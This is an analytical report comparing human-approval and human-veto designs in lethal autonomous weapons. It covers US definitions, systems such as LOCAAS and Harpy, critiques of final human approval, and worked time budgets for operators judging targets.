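# Human approval versus human veto in lethal autonomous weapons, and how each design fails

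## The two designs and the terms used for them

Armed forces now field weapons that can find, track and attack a target with very little human help. If they want a person to keep a say over each strike, they can use one of two designs. In an approval design, the weapon may not strike until an operator commands it to. In a veto design, the weapon strikes on its own unless an operator stops it in time. The operator is the person who can approve or veto a particular strike.

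An approval design and a veto design lead to different outcomes when the operator does not respond. In one example, an armed drone is circling above a road behind a front line when its software classifies a truck on camera as an enemy rocket launcher. A message appears on the operator's screen, but the operator is busy with a second drone and does not look up. If the drone has an approval design, it holds fire and the truck drives on, but if it has a veto design with a limit of twenty seconds, it strikes when the time runs out.

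A weapon's default is what it does when it receives nothing from its operator, and the two designs have opposite defaults. The weapon may receive nothing because the operator is busy, because the radio link has failed, or because the operator is looking at the picture and can't decide. Under a veto design, silence can also mean agreement, since an operator who is content with the strike doesn't need to do anything. The input to the weapon's software is the same in all these cases.

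Step by step, the designs run like this:

| State | Approval design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors pick up an object that fits the target description | The same |
| Propose | The screen shows the object and requests permission | The screen shows the object and gives notice of a strike |
| Wait | Until a command arrives or the chance has gone | Until a command arrives or time runs out |
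| Operator says yes | Strike | Strike |
| Operator says no | Stand down | Stand down |
| Operator is silent | Stand down | Strike |

Only the last row separates the outcomes. An approval design strikes on a yes and on nothing else; a veto design strikes on anything except a no. It follows that, for the same proposals and the same answers, the veto design carries out more strikes, and the surplus is exactly the number of proposals that nobody answered. If the operator always answered in time, the two weapons would behave identically. (That arithmetic holds the operator's answers fixed. In practice the design may change how carefully people look before they answer.)

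The veto window is the time between when the weapon gives notice of a strike and the last moment the operator can stop it. The lost-link rule is what a weapon has been set to do if it can no longer receive its operator's commands. This rule need not match the default. For example, a veto design could strike when a connected operator stays quiet but stand down when the connection drops.

Both designs are in service. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, reportedly work by approval, since the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* bases this account on a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The US Navy's Phalanx, a shipboard gun that shoots at incoming missiles, is closer to a veto design, because it can fire by itself while its crew keeps some means of control.

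### The automation scale

Engineers who study remote control have long placed such designs on a scale of ten levels of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their subject was undersea vehicles and the manipulator arms on them, but the scale has since spread to aircraft, drones and weapons. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reproduces the whole list. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It then informs the human at level 7, informs the human only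 on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the human.

Approval designs sit at level 5 and veto designs at level 6. Mitchell and colleagues equate these levels with two terms used by people who study drone operators, "management by consent" for level 5 and "management by exception" for level 6. Management by exception is so called because the human steps in only for exceptional cases.

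The steps on the scale are not equal in size. Moving from level 2 to level 3 replaces a full list of options with a shortlist, which saves the operator some reading. Moving from level 5 to level 6, from approval to veto, is also one step, but it reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. A veto window too short for anyone to use turns a level 6 weapon into a level 7 weapon, even if its manual describes a veto.

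*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the scale on other grounds, calling it "mind-limiting" because its single dimension makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. The paper treats automation and human control as separate quantities and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. This criticism has some force for weapons. A veto design with a long window and a clear picture of the target might give an operator more real control than an approval design that allows two seconds and shows a blurred image, although the scale ranks the approval design as giving more human control.

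In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a different fix, dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A weapon can have a different level of automation at each stage. The drone in the example searches and classifies without human help, and "level 5" or "level 6" describes only how it gets from a proposal to a strike.

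### In, on and out of the loop

Outside engineering, most people describe the same choice in terms of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act before the cycle can finish, which fits an approval design. A human on the loop watches the cycle and can interrupt it, which fits a veto design. A human out of the loop has no part in the attack once the weapon is active. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, is a plausible example.

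Writers do not keep to this usage. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats "on the loop" and "semi-autonomous" as the same thing. One of its examples, a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot, is an approval design because by default it will not operate until a human has selected the target.

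Writers disagree about Phalanx for a different reason. The entry classifies it as out of the loop, along with Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine", though it grants that such systems may allow for human control. So writers who consider only whether a person has controls will put Phalanx on the loop, while those who consider whether the person has time to use them will put it out of the loop. The entry also argues that an off switch is not enough to put a commander on the loop of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area, which seems right. The switch only controls whether the gun is active, whereas a veto design has to give the operator notice of a particular strike and time to stop it.

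Some of the confusion comes from mixing up what a weapon can do with how its users operate it. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, yet its users are said to require a human decision before each engagement. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the first is about the machine and the second is about the procedure for using it. Just Security also attributes the confusion to contractors, who tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

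Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have worked on these questions at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a spectrum, though people keep trying to treat it as a yes-or-no property. Where a weapon falls depends partly on technology and partly on how people choose to employ it. The same words can bring to mind a cruise missile that operates without GPS or a machine that picks its own victims. Horowitz and Kahn note that negotiators in Geneva took a decade to agree even on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons and still have not defined them. They attribute the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic partly to two different definitions of this kind.

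A reviewer who finds "on the loop" in a document can resolve most of the ambiguity by checking whether the weapon strikes when the operator gives no response.

### The US definitions

The most detailed official vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The directive categorizes weapons according to target selection, meaning the decision that a particular object, person or group is to be attacked. A weapon's category helps determine whether it needs senior approval.

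- A **semi-autonomous** weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself in.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
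- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The third category is a subset of the second, so a veto design is an autonomous weapon in US terms, however attentive its operator is. A manufacturer's claim that a human supervises the system does not change that classification.

The directive's categories match approval and veto closely but not exactly. It counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. The operator approves the strike before launch, and the missile needs no further approval to continue. The definition of operator supervision refers to limiting damage, so a weapon that hit one wrong target before its crew shut it down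 could arguably satisfy it. A veto design in the strict sense lets the operator stop that first strike too.

The definition also depends on the phrase "specific target group." The directive allows a particular formation of enemy tanks but rules out a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security gives the borderline example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one on the basis of the original selection.

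These definitions date from January 2023. In a 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the definitions may have changed since.

### The stages of an attack and its four outcomes

US doctrine commonly breaks an attack into six steps. *Find* means detecting a possible target, and *fix* means establishing where and what it is. *Track* means continuing to follow it. *Target* means deciding to attack it, with which weapon and on whose authority. *Engage* means using force against it, and one engagement is one use of force against one selected target. *Assess* means checking what effect the force had.

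In the truck example, the operator's yes or no comes between the target and engage steps. Machines can do much of the work before and after that decision. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact by themselves. Software may also have influenced the choice well before any weapon was involved. Horowitz and Kahn point out that some militaries use AI decision-support systems, which are not weapons, to recommend targets to commanders. An operator may then be approving a target that one program recommended and another found.

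A decision about whether to attack has four possible outcomes, two good and two bad. A right strike hits a legitimate target. A wrongful strike hits a target that should not have been attacked. A missed strike is a failure to attack a legitimate target, including a failure to intercept an incoming missile. Right restraint is a decision not to attack something that should not be attacked.

The Department of Defense has a related term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It overlaps with a wrongful strike but also covers unacceptable collateral damage, which can occur around a legitimate target. It fits awkwardly when an operator mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one and deliberately approves the strike. The directive has no term for a missed strike, but its definition of failure allows for the idea, because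 minimising failure there means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and does not mean "never engaging targets".

The default determines which error results when the operator does not respond. An approval design withholds the strike, and a veto design carries it out. Suppose an operator leaves ten proposed strikes unanswered, nine of them on legitimate targets. The approval design misses nine legitimate strikes, while the veto design carries out one wrongful strike. The veto design makes fewer errors, but that count ignores how serious each error is. If the nine targets are missiles heading for a crowded ship, missing them is a catastrophe. If they are trucks that a patrol could find again tomorrow, and the tenth target is a bus, the approval design is better despite making more errors.

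## Decide which step of an attack the human controls

In the truck example, the operator answers a question about one vehicle on a screen. On another weapon the same yes could cover a column of vehicles, any rocket launcher in a valley over the next half hour, or a plan for sixteen munitions that software has drawn up. A manufacturer can say that a human approves in all of these cases, so a reviewer has to establish what the human authorised and what they had seen at the time.

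Finding a target and deciding to strike it are separate tasks, and a designer can automate one without the other. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying the task. For weapons, they focus on target selection, and suggest the plainer terms "human-targeted" when a person selects the target and "self-targeted" when the weapon does.

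Most weapons fit one of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the human has seen | What the human authorised | What is left to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human picks the target | The target, or a sensor reading of it | An object, a particular group or a place | Steering, homing, detonation |
| The machine proposes and the human approves | Whatever the software put on the screen | Each object proposed | Which objects come up, in what order and with what evidence |
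| The human sets limits | Intelligence about an area | A class of object, within an area and a period | Which objects, where and when |

### The human picks the target

The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War was an early weapon that corrected a submarine crew's aim after they had authorised an attack on a particular ship. The crew found an enemy ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the propeller.

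A person can choose a target without seeing it directly. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot has only a computer's identification of the aircraft (typically from radar), its height and speed, and its response to friend-or-foe signals. Some missiles lock on only after launch and carry no data about the particular aircraft. Such a missile flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and accepts any aircraft that matches, even though the pilot formally authorised an attack on only one. The US directive expects tactics and procedures to close this gap.

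Other weapons attack a place. A GPS-guided bomb flies to coordinates, so the human authorises a strike on a location in the belief that the target is there. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, and in that time a launcher parked at the coordinates may leave and a bus may take its spot. Some missiles, such as the Block IV Tomahawk, carry a link that lets the operator redirect them in flight. Without such a link, the last human judgement about the target is made at launch.

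### The machine proposes and the human approves

In this design, the software searches for possible targets, classifies and ranks them, and then the operator approves or rejects each one it proposes. A later section examines how such software has performed in service.

What the operator sees before approving an attack varies widely. One screen might show live video of a truck with its launch tubes visible, while another might show a red symbol on a map with the label "launcher, 91%". An operator who approves the attack from the video has judged the object itself. Approving it from the symbol means judging that the software is probably right, which the operator could have done before the mission started. Neither operator has seen the objects that the software ruled out.

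*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It leaves open whether a human who approves or vetoes a machine's proposal is engaged enough in the decision to kill. The strictest ethical view in the study requires a human to reason affirmatively about every use of force, and pressing a button beside a symbol would hardly meet that standard.

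### The human sets an area, a period and a class

In this arrangement the operator launches the weapon without a particular target in mind. For example, an operator who knows that an armoured brigade moved into a forest yesterday and that the villages nearby are empty may authorise attacks on tanks in that forest for the next thirty minutes. Boulanin and colleagues write that the environment then triggers the weapon, and that its user does not know the specific target, the time or the place of the strike.

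They also point out that a person looking at a target can hold fire even when the law would permit the strike, out of mercy or because something seems off. The user gives up that discretion with a weapon that strikes whenever sensor data match a profile, unless someone is watching and has the time and means to step in. Limits on where and when the weapon can operate make up for some of this loss, and the choice of limits is discussed near the end.

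The same hardware can belong in either the first or the last row of the table. A homing torpedo fired from a submarine pursues a ship that the crew chose. The PMK-2, a sea mine that Russia and China have, releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes, without anyone having chosen that ship. Scharre and Horowitz therefore group such mines with weapons that select their own targets, although the torpedo inside may be no more sophisticated than one a crew fires.

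### Wide-area search munitions

The US Air Force spent years on a weapon of this last type, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), and then added a human operator. Built by Lockheed Martin, LOCAAS was a winged missile about 80 centimetres long, with a small jet engine that could run for up to 30 minutes and a laser radar that scanned the ground for vehicles. The original version was fire-and-forget. *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009) describes it flying preset search patterns until it found a target or ran out of fuel. A programme summary on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the goals: a launch range of more than 100 kilometres, a search area of 50 square kilometres per munition, sixteen munitions per fighter, and a price of $33,000 per munition in 1998 dollars.

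The seeker could tell vehicles apart, at least on a test range. On its last flight, an early unpowered version picked a Scud missile launcher out of an array of tank targets, the journalist Graham Warwick reported. People had decided beforehand what would count as a target, but no human chose the Scud during the flight.

The programme's goals also included a "low false target attack rate", which implies that a commander would have been authorising some risk of mistaken attacks. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the software mistakes something harmless for a target once in every 200 square kilometres, and that the search area holds no real targets. A munition that covers 50 square kilometres then has about a 22 per cent chance of making a wrongful strike (1 − e^(−50/200)). Sixteen munitions, each searching a separate area of that size, would make three or four wrongful strikes on average.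 A commander who launches them accepts that number without seeing any of the objects they might hit.

Mistakes of this kind also hurt the attacker because, as Jacques points out in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, each attack uses up a searching munition. A munition that dives on a farm tractor can no longer hit the launcher two kilometres further on.

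#### What the data link added

By the mid-2000s, the developers had restored a role for a human operator. According to Parsch's *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (2006), the company added a two-way satellite link because fully autonomous attack, with no option for an operator to intervene, was undesirable in many tactical situations. Savage, O'Neal and Brown say in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (2006) that the link let one operator monitor and control several munitions, which could also send back what they saw and so serve as scouts.

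The main demonstration took place in Florida in October 2005. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) calls it an "operator-in-the-loop" test. The munition flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, searching a planned area and reporting what it found. An Air Force operator with a map on a laptop then redirected it to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range. The operator could also tell the munition to break off or abort.

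These powers gave a human real control, since redirecting the munition in flight turned a search weapon into one with a human-picked target. But breaking off and aborting are vetoes, and SpaceWar's account mentions no rule that the munition needed human approval before attacking something it had found itself. If it would have attacked unless told to stop, it was a veto design, even though its name included "in the loop".

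The US military never deployed LOCAAS, but the idea behind it has returned. In May 2026 the Pentagon chose Shield AI's Hivemind software for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136. SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms With Hivemind Software* (2026) describes a pilot programme for swarms "under the control of a single operator", a phrase that could fit any row of the table.

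#### The Air Force study of operator control

Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory simulated how one person might handle a group of munitions modeled on LOCAAS. In *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009), twelve men from an Air Force base used a map on a laptop and a poster with pictures of possible targets. Each man handled groups of 4, 8 and 16 munitions, nine times in each of two modes.

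In manual mode, the operator authorised each pairing of a munition with a target separately, and that munition then attacked immediately. In cooperative mode, software coordinated the munitions to arrive together, and no attack began until the operator had authorised every pairing. A human therefore approved every strike in both modes.

| Average result (cooperative / manual) | 4 munitions | 8 munitions | 16 munitions |
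|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority targets hit | 3.33 / 3.27 | 6.66 / 6.55 | 12.30 / 12.52 |
| Time to plan | 22 / 39 | 36 / 61 | 70 / 105 |
| Time from authorisation to last attack | 117 / 63 | 125 / 66 | 148 / 75 |
| Spread of arrival times (standard deviation) | 2 / 10 | 1 / 18 | 9 / 27 |
| Workload score | 14 / 29 | 15 / 39 | 21 / 51 |

(The times are presumably in seconds.)

The number of hits hardly changed. Approving one pairing at a time made planning take 50 to 75 per cent longer and at least doubled the workload the men reported. It also meant the munitions arrived at different times, which matters if the first explosion warns everyone else. The cooperative attacks took longer to finish after authorisation, because some munitions had to fly a longer route for all of them to arrive at once.

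The study can't show that package approval has no drawbacks. Carretta and colleagues had meant to compare false alarms, meaning attacks on the wrong things, but counted only two across all the men, in what the design implies were 648 trials. The task gave operators so little chance to make mistakes that it can't show whether a man approving sixteen strikes together would notice that one was wrong. There is some reason to worry that he wouldn't, because planning time in cooperative mode with sixteen munitions works out to about four and a half seconds per munition, including the time spent picking targets. The study also had no condition in which munitions attacked without authorisation, so it provides no evidence on how approval compares with veto.

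### Harpy and its relatives

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), looks for the signal of an enemy radar and dives into its source, whereas LOCAAS looked for the shape of a vehicle. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls it "fully autonomous" and lists fire-and-forget among its selling points. The human authorises attacks on a class of targets, radars that match stored criteria, in a broad area, and nobody sees the particular radar before Harpy attacks it.

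The American HARM missile also destroys radars, but unlike Harpy, it has to be launched at a specific one. Scharre and Horowitz attribute the difference to flight time. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it is airborne for about four and a half minutes. If its user fires it with no radar in mind, it will almost certainly hit nothing. Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres per hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to wait for a radar to switch on. Its user can therefore launch it before a target has been found, even if its seeker is no more sophisticated than HARM's. A reviewer who examined only the recognition software could miss this difference.

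Harpy's class of targets is narrower and easier to recognise than "tank" or "truck", because few things give off a signal like an air-defence radar. The weapon can use the signal to identify the radar, but not to detect who is standing next to it or whether the crew has parked it beside a clinic.

IAI's later models put a person closer to the strike. Harop carries a camera, and a satellite link lets the operator select targets while it circles, as FlightGlobal reported when the weapon was in development. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises a "man-in-the-loop attack" and the ability to abort. The smaller Mini Harpy has both a camera and a radar seeker, and IAI offers it with a man in the loop or fully autonomous "as an option". A legislator therefore can't tell whether the Mini Harpy has human approval without knowing the setting.

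Outsiders watching a strike may also be unable to tell whether a human controlled it. The manufacturer of Turkey's Kargu-2 drone says a human operator carries out its strikes. After a 2021 UN report on the drone's possible use in Libya without a data connection to an operator, some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this, as Just Security notes.

### The argument that final approval comes too late

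Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, think the decision to strike is often made before the human approval step, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they call the standard answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a human is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have influenced where forces are and which targets rank highest, and the human chooses from what is left. Requiring approval at every earlier step would remove the speed that made the software attractive.

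Their remedy is to build the commander's intent into the software from the start. They model a machine's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies represent slow-changing factors such as policy and the mission's aim, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow part and turns the quick part up or down according to risk and context. The resulting behaviour is S(f), which equals W(f) × A(f) if the weighting function works as an ordinary filter.

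This is a reasonable way to describe priorities, but it is some way from a control system that anyone could inspect. The article does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, and it reports no test. The idea is also harder to apply to weapons, because a filter can reduce a tendency to a fifth of its strength, but a weapon either fires or holds fire. The software therefore needs a threshold to turn the graded quantity into one or the other, and whoever sets that threshold is making the decision that a reviewer is looking for.

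Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, reaches a similar diagnosis with a more careful argument. (The kill chain is the military's name for the steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the result.) She examines agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, when armed forces use them to merge sensor feeds and intelligence reports into one picture. For human judgement to count, she argues, it must at least be part of the explanation of why one target was hit and another was not. That explanation lies mostly in the aims of the mission and the data used to pick out the target. An agent of this kind interprets the data, breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals of its own, and determines when to consult a human, so the person at the end of the process reasons about a selection the agent has already made.

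She compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent man. Anyone asking why this happened would point to the omitted video, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. She discusses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, as an example of the job they might do, but notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice uses one. Her argument also counts against the remedy in Breaking Defense, which is to build in the commander's intent. That works only if the software preserves the intent, and she expects it to get lost when an agent keeps re-translating the aim into new sub-goals. She would rather have some rules that don't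 depend on the language model's interpretation.

### What a last check can still catch

Even critics of the final check see some use for it. Davidovic accepts that human engagement can reduce the risks from object-recognition software that picks targets for one-way weapons, a category that includes the truck example and LOCAAS. Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* (2026), published a month before the Breaking Defense article, includes mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. Another article from their institute, INSS, credits human-in-the-loop control with legal clarity and control over escalation.

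The prosecutor comparison also doesn't show that prosecutors are useless. The officer's omission explains the wrongful charge, but a prosecutor who asked for the video would have dropped the case. A check can prevent harm even if it isn't the main explanation of what happens when it fails. Suppose software proposes a hundred strikes, ten of them wrong, and an operator with live video rejects six of those ten. That leaves four wrongful strikes instead of ten, which is a large improvement whatever the main cause of the remaining four.

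The benefit depends on the operator seeing evidence that the software has not filtered. Live video will show that a supposed launcher is a bus, but not that the software merged two reports about different houses, because the operator will see a house either way. An operator who sees only the software's summary is in the same position as the prosecutor with the edited file, and Davidovic's argument applies in full.

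The person making the last check can also use information that wasn't available during planning. A commander who sets the rules at dawn can't know that a school bus will pull up behind the launcher at noon, but an operator with a current view of the target can see it.

Even with better video, an operator who makes only the final check can remove a wrong target from the list but can't restore a launcher that the software dismissed an hour earlier, or notice that it ranked the targets badly. Final approval therefore protects against wrongful strikes much more than against missed targets. Annett and Giordano are right on this point that control has to begin earlier, but that is a reason to add people at earlier steps, not to remove the person at the end.

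### Questions that locate the decision

A reviewer can find out what the human decides by asking the programme office or the manufacturer:

- If a different object of the same type had turned up, would the same authorisation have covered it? If so, the human authorised a class.
- What exactly was on the screen at the moment of the yes (live video, an old image, a label, a map symbol), and how old was it?
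- How many strikes does one yes cover, and can the operator reject one of them without cancelling the rest?
- After the yes, what can the weapon still change? Adjusting its route is a minor matter, but switching to another target is a new decision.
- Does the operator have any source of evidence that the targeting software did not select or summarise?
- Can anyone see what the software discarded, during the mission or afterwards?
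- Who wrote the target description and set the confidence threshold, and can the software alter either one during a mission?
- If the weapon has more than one mode, which mode do these answers describe, and who can change it?

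## Work out how much time the human has

An operator with live video can spot that a supposed launcher is a bus if there is time to look. Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons often call for such time without specifying how much. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites a survey of these proposals by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, whose examples include "sufficient time for deliberation" and "potential for timely intervention". A reviewer has to turn such phrases into seconds or minutes for a particular weapon and target.

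### How to build a time budget

The budget starts with the time between the first moment a sensor could pick up the target and the moment a strike would be useless. The machine's share comes off first, and the operator gets what is left:

*human time = time until the strike is useless − sensing − identification − weapon flight*

In that time the operator has to notice the proposal, understand what is on the screen, decide, and transmit an answer to the weapon.

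The operator's time to intervene runs from when something appears on the screen to when nobody can call the strike back. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) measures the time to intervene in a cyber attack in the same way, from when an action becomes observable to when it becomes irreversible. A shell cannot be recalled once it leaves the barrel, but some missiles can be aborted until shortly before impact.

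Reacting to an alert takes only a small part of the time a human operator needs. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that even a perfectly attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it. Understanding the problem can take far longer. For *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues had five experienced military drone operators monitor the health of several simulated aircraft at once. With warning indicators on the screen, the operators detected most faults in about five seconds, but finding the source of a fault took them 13 minutes on average. Graphs showing how each reading had changed over time cut this to less than five minutes in 95 per cent of cases. These figures don't carry over to weapons, because the operators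 were diagnosing engine faults rather than judging targets. Still, a weapons trial that measures only how fast operators respond to an alert will leave out most of what they have to do.

### A ship and a sea-skimming missile

Suppose a warship has a radar antenna 20 metres above the water, and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it crosses the radar horizon. In normal weather, when the air bends radar beams slightly downwards, the distance to that horizon in kilometres is

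*4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)*

with both heights in metres, which gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, makes the same assumption about the air and gets 31.8 km for a 30-metre antenna.

Suppose also that the ship has to destroy the missile 5 km away, that its interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and that tracking and identification take 6 seconds. (These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any real ship.)

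| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from the horizon to 5 km | 75.5 | 25.2 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Tracking and identification | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Left for the human | 63.9 | 13.6 |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the human's time by almost four fifths, because the machine still takes just as long. If the operator facing the faster missile needs five seconds to notice the alert and one second to send a command, they have less than eight seconds to understand the situation and decide.

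Real crews have worked to similar limits. The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons in the Red Sea 51 times during a deployment that ended in May 2024. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes its commander, Jeremy Robertson, as saying that dealing with one of these missiles took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. Ballistic missiles descend from a great height, so the horizon formula doesn't apply to them. In that time the crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody was out on deck. A trained crew can evidently do something useful in so few seconds. However, Robertson declined to discuss the ship's weapons in detail, so it's unclear how much of the work was automatic.

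The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Changing them one at a time gives:

| Change | Human time at 300 m/s | Human time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna at 30 m | 78 s | 18 s |
| Missile at 2 m | 53 s | 10 s |
| Radar first detects the missile at 20 km | 38 s | 5 s |
| Interception at 3 km | 73 s | 18 s |
| Time kept for a second shot, with 3 s to check the first | 52 s | None (3.5 s short) |
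| Radar on an aircraft at 1,000 m | 437 s | 138 s |

To keep time for a second shot at the faster missile, the system would have to launch the first interceptor before the six seconds of tracking and identification were over. A human would then have no time to judge the target, whether the design requires approval or allows a veto.

Letting the missile come closer gives the human a few more seconds to decide but reduces the margin for error. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of another destroyer (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about six seconds.

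Moving the radar onto an aircraft adds the most time. From 1,000 metres up, the horizon for this missile is about 140 km away, which would give the crew more than two minutes even at the higher speed. That is a best case, because many aircraft radars are too weak to detect a small missile that far away, and the aircraft would also have to pass the track to the ship. A reviewer who is told that there is no time for a human decision should still check whether a different sensor would provide enough.

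### A munition above a parked vehicle

A loitering munition, which circles over an area before it strikes, can give its operator much more time. Suppose its software finds a parked rocket launcher when the munition has 15 minutes of fuel left. If identification takes 10 seconds and the dive takes 20, the operator has 14.5 minutes to decide. Larger weapons can wait longer. *Tactical Tomahawk*, a product page from the supplier L3Harris, describes a missile that can loiter over a target area "for some hours". With this much time, the operator can zoom in, compare the picture with earlier images, ask a colleague, or wait for a pedestrian to walk away.

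The launcher might drive off at any moment, so the deadline is less certain than the ship's. If the launcher leaves, the munition can try to follow it. If the munition loses it, someone may be able to make up for the missed strike later, but once the missile has hit the ship, it is too late to stop it.

Designers or commanders set some short deadlines that have no physical cause. In the truck example, the veto design strikes after twenty seconds, but nothing about a truck on a road makes a later strike useless. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) refers to reports of officers approving machine-proposed targets in as little as twenty seconds, a pace that can come from pressure to strike often. If a manufacturer specifies a veto window, the reviewer should ask what would make a strike useless after the window closes, and if nothing would, the window can be longer.

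### Several targets and one operator

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes people as "serial processors" when a problem is complex. They can switch quickly between tasks but solve only one hard problem at a time, so the others wait in a queue.

Suppose four of the slower missiles cross the horizon together, and one operator needs 20 seconds to judge each. The operator finishes the judgements after 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds. The limit is about 64 seconds, so only the first three are in time. Against four of the faster missiles, an operator who needed only five seconds for each would judge two in time.

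The operator can still run out of time when the missiles are spread out. If one arrives every 15 seconds and each takes 20 seconds to judge, the operator falls five seconds further behind with each missile. The operator judges the first nine within the limit, but the decision on the tenth comes after 65 seconds, one second too late.

Queues also form when the operator has time to spare on average, because proposals sometimes bunch together. If they arrive at random and each takes 20 seconds to judge, the average wait before the operator starts on one is 20ρ ÷ 2(1 − ρ) seconds, where ρ is the share of the operator's time spent judging:

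| Share of time busy | Proposals per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 10 s |
| 70% | 126 | 23 s |
| 90% | 162 | 90 s |

Between the last two rows, the number of proposals goes up by less than a third, but the wait almost quadruples. At 90 per cent, the average wait alone is longer than the time budget for the slower missile. The formula also assumes that the operator performs no worse under load. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

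Figures averaged over a whole day hide how little time a crew has when several weapons arrive in the same minute, and the attacker chooses the timing. On 26 December 2023, Nieberg notes, the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 Houthi drones and missiles over ten hours. At 20 seconds each, judging them all would take less than six minutes. An analyst quoted by Military Times said it "remains to be seen" how well crews would handle salvos in a more complex attack.

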